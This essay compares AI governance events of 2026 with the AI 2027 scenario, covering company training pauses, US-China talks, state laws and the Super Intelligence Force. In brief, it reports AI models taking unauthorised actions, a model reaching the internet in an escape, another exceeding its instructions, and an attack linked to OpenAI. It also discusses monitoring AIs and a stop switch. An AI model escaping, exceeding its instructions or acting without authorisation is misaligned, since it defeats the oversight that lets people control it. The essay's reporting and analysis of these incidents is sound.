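Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in late September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House announced this on 25 September and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. In the statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits". They use different names for the talks, and neither side commits to slowing AI development.

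On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reports that Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

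Most Americans tell pollsters they care more about developing AI safely than about staying ahead, and the people who rallied in San Francisco on 14 November wanted a treaty banning superintelligence. The agenda Bessent had described four days earlier was much more modest, and nothing suggests that the rallies changed it. Still, an incident channel is a real step, though a small one, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* the President rejects China's offer of a pause treaty in November 2027.

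### How long disclosure took

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | When the public learned | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training | OpenAI | 18 August, after it had ended | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities |
| Pause of several weeks in riskier training | Anthropic | 31 August, when most of it had resumed | Its models' unauthorised actions |
| Restart of the largest run, 28 August | OpenAI | 4 days later | New safeguards in place |
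| 11-day pause from 20 September | OpenAI | Within about 5 days | A model reached the internet |
| Dialogue with China | Trump and Xi | Within a day | Shared risks and benefits |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Late September, before the planned launch | The model exceeded its instructions |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Trump and six companies | The same day | Safety without heavy regulation |
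| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Trump | The same day, but the charter only through the press | Keeping America's lead and studying the risks |

The governments' decisions became public quickly because they were meant partly to be seen. The companies took longer, but their delays of a few weeks were short compared with the roughly eight months for which OpenBrain hides Agent-2's abilities. The table probably understates the typical delay because it leaves out decisions that were never disclosed, such as any project a company paused in 2026 without mentioning it.

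### Laws, inquiries and a letter

The public could influence these decisions mainly through legislatures, and the states acted first. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI safety. California's requires companies that build the most advanced models to publish how they manage the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024.

The California law had a visible but modest effect on OpenAI. The company published a Frontier Governance Framework in response to the law and to the European Union's AI rules, CIO Dive reports. OpenAI says the document applies relevant parts of its existing approach to particular legal duties, and that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI would not have published the framework without the law, but that summer's pauses would probably have happened anyway.

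OpenAI then asked California to go further and require companies to watch for serious incidents while they train and test models, according to its policy newsletter. The request suggests that the law didn't yet clearly cover the conduct that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also serves OpenAI's interests, because the company had already paid for this monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models, and a law would make its competitors pay for it too. California voters benefit whatever OpenAI's motive, and a legislature can much more easily pass a rule that a leading company wants.

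Congress moved more slowly. In August some members were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's office website. By November OpenAI had built its own stop switch, which staff or a monitoring AI can use to halt any of the company's research tasks within 35 seconds. Such a bill might settle whether anyone in government should also be able to halt them.

The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, also opened inquiries into AI companies. Inquiries can force companies to hand over documents they would never publish, so they might reveal who inside OpenAI made which decisions and why. But they are slow, and the Commission's independence is open to question because its chairman also helps run the President's Super Intelligence Force.

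More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a joint letter in July. In 2018, Google employees got their company to leave Project Maven, but the 2026 signatories worked for competing companies, which makes it harder for any one employer to give them what they want. Neither OpenAI's statement of 18 August nor *Path to Astra* mentions the letter. This is only weak evidence that the letter had no influence, since companies don't like to admit that their staff have pushed them. But the attack was reason enough for OpenAI to stop, and if the letter had any influence, it was more likely on the leaders' calls in September to pace the industry.

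### Did anyone mention public opinion?

The companies explained their pauses by citing their own standards. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". In its long posts, OpenAI wrote about being transparent but never about what the public wanted. Amodei came closest to citing public opinion when he wrote in August that the public's negative view of AI amounted to a crisis of trust, but Anthropic did not give that as a reason for its pause.

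Officials did invoke the public. On 17 October, two and a half weeks before the midterms, Clayton said that "the American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat" and want to know that "we're requiring" the companies to deal with any harm they caused, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). At the time the Accord was voluntary, and his task force was only considering mandatory reporting. He was probably right about what people wanted, but most of what he could offer them was reassurance.

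Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went furthest in a company post reported on 1 December, which proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and said that society should decide where those limits lie. The post appeared hours after Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of development. It doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. The limits would be based partly on a score for how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.

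Safety incidents explain the timing of most of the pauses. OpenAI stopped work right after the July attack and the September escape, and Anthropic's pause followed its own incidents. Commercial interest better explains how long the pauses lasted and what work they exempted. OpenAI kept working on customer products throughout its first pause, according to Fortune (2026), and both companies were seeking investors. Commercial interest can also favour caution, because another break-in shortly before a share sale would be expensive.

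Politics best explains the government's choices. Trump wanted to stay ahead of China and disliked binding rules, but he faced an election and a run of alarming news. A voluntary accord and an advisory body, the mildest measures available, let him respond to the news without slowing the companies down. He might not have bothered with either if voters had been indifferent, so the public may have helped get him to act.

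### The scenario's leak and committee

In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower tells the public about Agent-4, public anger frightens Congress, and the White House sets up the Oversight Committee within weeks. In 2026, the alarming news came from the victim of the attack, from a British government institute and from the companies, and the public showed little anger. Marches stayed small, and AI hardly registered in Gallup's polls. The White House still created a new body, about eleven weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack.

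In 2026 officials responded to alarming incidents without a national uproar, which is some evidence that the backlash in the scenario was not needed to bring about some form of control. But the body they created, the Super Intelligence Force, was far weaker than the fictional committee. The committee controls OpenBrain's AIs, whereas the Force writes a report and the companies keep control of their models. An angrier public might have got a more powerful body, as the scenario assumes, though not necessarily one with more citizens on it.

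Both bodies include a vice president and defence officials, and neither has a seat for a voter or a union. The fictional committee also includes technology executives. The Force's reported members don't include the head of any AI company, though David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, takes part from outside.

The clearest difference is that OpenAI twice stopped when its models did something dangerous, while OpenBrain's leaders propose to continue at almost full speed despite worse evidence about Agent-4. Stopping may be easier in 2026 because a pause loses less progress. In the scenario's September 2027, AI makes algorithmic research about 50 times faster, so an 11-day pause would lose OpenBrain about a year and a half of ordinary progress while a Chinese rival is two months behind. Real companies would face that choice only if AI sped up their research as much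 as it does in the story.
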